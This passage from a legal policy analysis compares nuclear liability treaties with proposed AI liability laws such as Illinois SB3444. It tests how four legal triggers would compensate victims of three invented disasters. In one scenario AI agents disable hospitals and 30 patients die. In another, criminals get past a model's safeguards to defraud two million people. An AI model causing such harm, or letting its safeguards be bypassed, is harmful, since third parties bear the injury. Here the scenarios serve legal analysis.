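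It is unclear whether "rights in property" covers loss of use. The nuclear definition lists loss of use separately from damage to property, which suggests that legislators who want to count loss of use can name it. But "rights in property" is broader than "property", and a court might hesitate to treat the extra words as meaningless.

Stolen data is an even harder case, because a thief who copies a file leaves the owner with the original. If the file holds a secret drug formula, the owner has a good argument, because the Supreme Court has recognized trade secrets as a form of property. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, the hospital loses the use of them, so the argument about computers applies. A patient whose diagnosis appears online has the weakest claim under this wording, because SB3444 does not count loss of privacy and American courts have often declined to treat personal information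 as the property of the person it describes.

### Workers and users

Nuclear law treats people inside the plant differently from people nearby. An electrician injured by radiation while working on a reactor generally claims workers' compensation, which pays limited benefits without proof of fault. The U.S. Code excludes such claims from the nuclear scheme if the worker's job was connected with the activity that caused the incident. A driver delivering furniture to a nearby office could claim as a member of the public.

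The treaties do not exclude workers. The amended Paris text lets each country decide how health insurance and workers' compensation apply alongside nuclear claims, and whether those systems can recover their costs from the operator. Both treaties exclude the nuclear installation itself and property on the site that serves it. Otherwise, the owner's claim for a wrecked reactor could use up much of the money meant for victims.

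A frontier model has no site, though the developer's own offices and computers are a reasonable equivalent. Customers are harder to classify. A hospital that buys an AI agent can negotiate the price and may accept a contract that limits the developer's liability, but its patients have no part in that negotiation. Tran similarly separates harm to third parties from losses that developers, system owners and deployers bear themselves. If one of the disabled hospitals had deployed the agents, it would count as a deployer and its patients as third parties.

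Excluding every user would go too far, because it would leave out most people whom a chatbot could harm psychologically, such as a teenager who becomes ill after months of conversations with one. These users have no more bargaining power than people who live near a nuclear reactor.

The Paris Convention has a compromise for vehicles that carry nuclear material. The owner can claim for damage to the vehicle, but paying that claim cannot reduce the operator's liability for other damage below €80 million. An AI law could treat business customers the same way. Under a $1 billion cap with $700 million reserved for other victims, business customers would get at most $300 million if those victims needed the full $700 million.

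The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency text also allows a country to let courts reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was grossly negligent. Few victims of a reactor accident would have been grossly negligent, but many victims of fraud have ignored a warning from their bank, and a developer could use this rule to question each of them about it.

### Victims abroad

The American nuclear definition covers damage in other countries if the incident happens in the United States, so a Canadian farmer can claim for fallout from a reactor in New York. This rule depends on knowing where the incident happened. In the hospital attack, the software company might be in Toronto, the servers in Virginia and the dead patients in São Paulo, and each place could arguably count as the location.

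The Vienna Convention's coverage of foreign victims has changed. In 1964 a committee concluded that the original treaty did not cover damage in countries that had not joined it. According to the IAEA, the main reason for excluding those countries is that more claimants would reduce each victim's share, and the countries would offer nothing in return. But the exclusion may also affect a member's own citizens if they are abroad when an accident happens, and leaving foreign victims unpaid may conflict with international law.

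Since the 1997 amendments, the treaty has covered damage "wherever suffered", except that a member may exclude damage in a nonmember country that has a nuclear installation and does not offer equivalent benefits. The amended Paris Convention reaches a similar result by listing the countries it covers, including those with no nuclear installations.

An AI version of this rule would always cover victims in countries without a frontier developer. Citizens of a country with one could claim from the American fund only if their country offered American victims comparable compensation.

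Covering foreign victims can greatly reduce what domestic victims receive. If half of the losses in the hospital attack occur in the United States, American victims have $950 million of claims. A $1 billion fund that excluded foreigners could pay those claims in full, but a fund open to everyone, and to every kind of loss, would pay 53 percent. A fund could also reserve money for each group. The supplementary nuclear treaty sets aside half of its international fund for damage outside the country where the accident happened.

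Excluding foreign victims may not protect the developer. A family in Canada could sue in a Canadian court, which would not have to apply an American cap. The nuclear liability treaties prevent this among their members by sending all claims from an incident to the courts of one country, usually the one where it happened. Foreign victims then give up the right to sue at home in exchange for access to the fund.

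A legal right to sue abroad may be of little use to someone with a small loss and no lawyer there. The IAEA protocol lets a government sue on behalf of its citizens and residents if they agree, which could help thousands of people with claims of $2,000 each. Tran points to the no-fault programs for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines, which covered victims even in countries with weak courts and insurance markets. He doubts that governments should pay for a similar program for AI, because private companies would keep the profits while the public bore the losses.

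SB3444 does not specify where victims must be. If a pathogen killed 60 people in Illinois and 80 in Canada, the total would reach the bill's minimum of 100 only if the Canadian deaths counted. Courts often presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders, but counting deaths abroad to classify an event is different from regulating what people do there.

### Three disasters under four triggers

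The hospital attack and two other invented disasters show how much depends on the trigger:

- In disaster A, a man makes a pathogen with a model's help and releases it in Chicago. It kills 140 people, and each family's claim is worth $10 million, for a total of $1.4 billion. A laboratory supplier had sold him equipment without making the required checks.
- Disaster B is the hospital attack. Nobody other than the 30 patients who die suffers a serious injury.
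- In disaster C, many separate criminal groups use the same trick to get past a model's safeguards. Over three years they take $2,000 from each of two million people, or $4 billion in all.

The four triggers are:

- "Any occurrence", which adapts the American nuclear definition to harm from a frontier model and has no minimum loss.
- SB3444's definition of critical harm.
- A single-incident threshold with the figures in California's SB 53, which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
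- A certified event, for which an official must find that a model was a substantial cause and that the damage was substantial. The damage test uses two of the figures for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO) in the eCFR: five deaths or hospitalizations within 30 days, or $5 million of losses.

To make the comparison fair, each trigger leads to the same regime. The developer is liable without proof of fault, carries insurance up to a cap of $1 billion per incident, and is the only company that victims can sue. The regime covers the same types of damage as the American nuclear scheme, including loss of use. Certification triggers the cap here, although an ENO finding does not in the nuclear scheme. In every case, investigators have evidence of what the model did.

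| Trigger | A: pathogen | B: hospitals | C: fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any occurrence | Inside. Gain: 71 percent from an insured payer, with no need to prove fault. Lose: the other 29 percent and the claim against the supplier | Inside, except suppliers and staff. Gain: 67 percent without proving fault. Lose: the other 33 percent and claims against the software company | Inside, but the AMOUNT IS UNCLEAR. Gain: $500 to $2,000 each without proving fault. Lose: up to $1,500 each and claims against banks |
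| SB3444's wording | Inside, with the same gains and losses | UNCLEAR. Inside only if lost use counts as "damages to rights in property" | Probably outside. Keep: full claims against everyone. Lack: easier proof and an insured payer |
| Single-incident threshold | Inside, with the same gains and losses | Probably outside. Keep: full claims against everyone. Lack: easier proof and an insured payer | UNCLEAR. Inside, at $500 each, if the frauds are one incident; otherwise probably outside |
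| Certified event | Inside if the official certifies it, with the same gains and losses | Inside if the official certifies it, with the same gains and losses as under "any occurrence" | UNCLEAR. The official must decide which frauds belong together |

Disaster A is the easiest to classify because many people die at once from a biological weapon. With liability capped at $1 billion, about 71 percent of the $1.4 billion in claims is paid, so each family receives about $7.1 million, about $2.9 million less than it claimed. Under SB3444 itself, a developer that met the bill's conditions would owe the families nothing, though they could still sue the laboratory supplier.

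The hospital attack produces a different result under almost every trigger. Thirty deaths are too few for SB3444 or the single-incident threshold, so the result depends on the financial test. The single-incident threshold's phrase "damage to, or loss of, property" is harder to read as covering lost use than the Illinois wording is. Under the certified trigger, the deaths alone satisfy the damage test, and the hospitals can also claim their lost income. Because those claims are paid from the same fund, the families receive $200 million instead of $300 million.

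In disaster C, the "any occurrence" rule clearly covers the loss of money, but the payment depends on the number of incidents. If each theft counts as a separate incident, none comes near the cap, and the developer owes the whole $4 billion. If all the thefts count as one incident, the victims share $1 billion and receive $500 each.

SB3444 probably excludes the frauds because people directed them. The developer might argue that its model aided a crime by writing the criminals' messages, and that nobody intervened while it wrote them. That argument seems weak, since a criminal asked for each message and chose who would receive it.

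The single-incident threshold could also lead to unequal compensation for the victims of disaster C. A group of criminals acting alone would need to rob more than 500,000 people to pass $1 billion, but only 2,500 to reach the certified trigger's $5 million. If an official certified each large criminal group separately, its victims would get the full $2,000 each, while people who lost the same amount to a smaller group would have to go to court.

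### When victims are better off outside

A victim outside the regime can still sue for the whole loss, but must win the case and then collect the money. The families in disaster A receive 71 percent of their losses inside the regime. The table shows the share they can expect outside it, leaving aside legal costs and assuming that they win or lose together and that the developer is the only defendant with money. Each figure is the chance of winning multiplied by the share of the judgment that the developer can pay.

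| Chance of proving fault and causation | Developer can pay $1.4 billion | Developer can pay only $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 20 percent | 7 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 18 percent |
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 32 percent |

The families do better outside only if they have a very strong case against a developer that can pay. Courts have been reluctant to hold manufacturers responsible for their customers' crimes, so the first row is probably more realistic than the last. A claim against the laboratory supplier could improve the families' position outside if the supplier was clearly at fault and well insured.

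Disaster B may be different because no criminal intervened between the developer and the harm. If the evidence of fault is strong and the developer is wealthy, the families would do better under the single-incident threshold, which probably leaves them outside the cap, than under the certified trigger, which pays 67 percent. If the evidence is weak or the developer is close to bankruptcy, they would prefer the certified trigger.

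The fraud victims may rarely be able to pursue a full claim outside the AI regime. Few people would spend $20,000 on experts to recover $2,000, and a joint lawsuit would be difficult because different criminals deceived the victims in different ways. But some victims can get a refund from their bank, which is a better remedy than either the fund or a lawsuit. American banks must generally refund electronic transfers that a customer did not authorize and reported promptly, though usually not payments that a criminal tricked the customer into making. If the AI regime made the developer the only company that victims could claim from, a customer entitled to a $2,000 refund from her bank might receive $500 from the fund instead.
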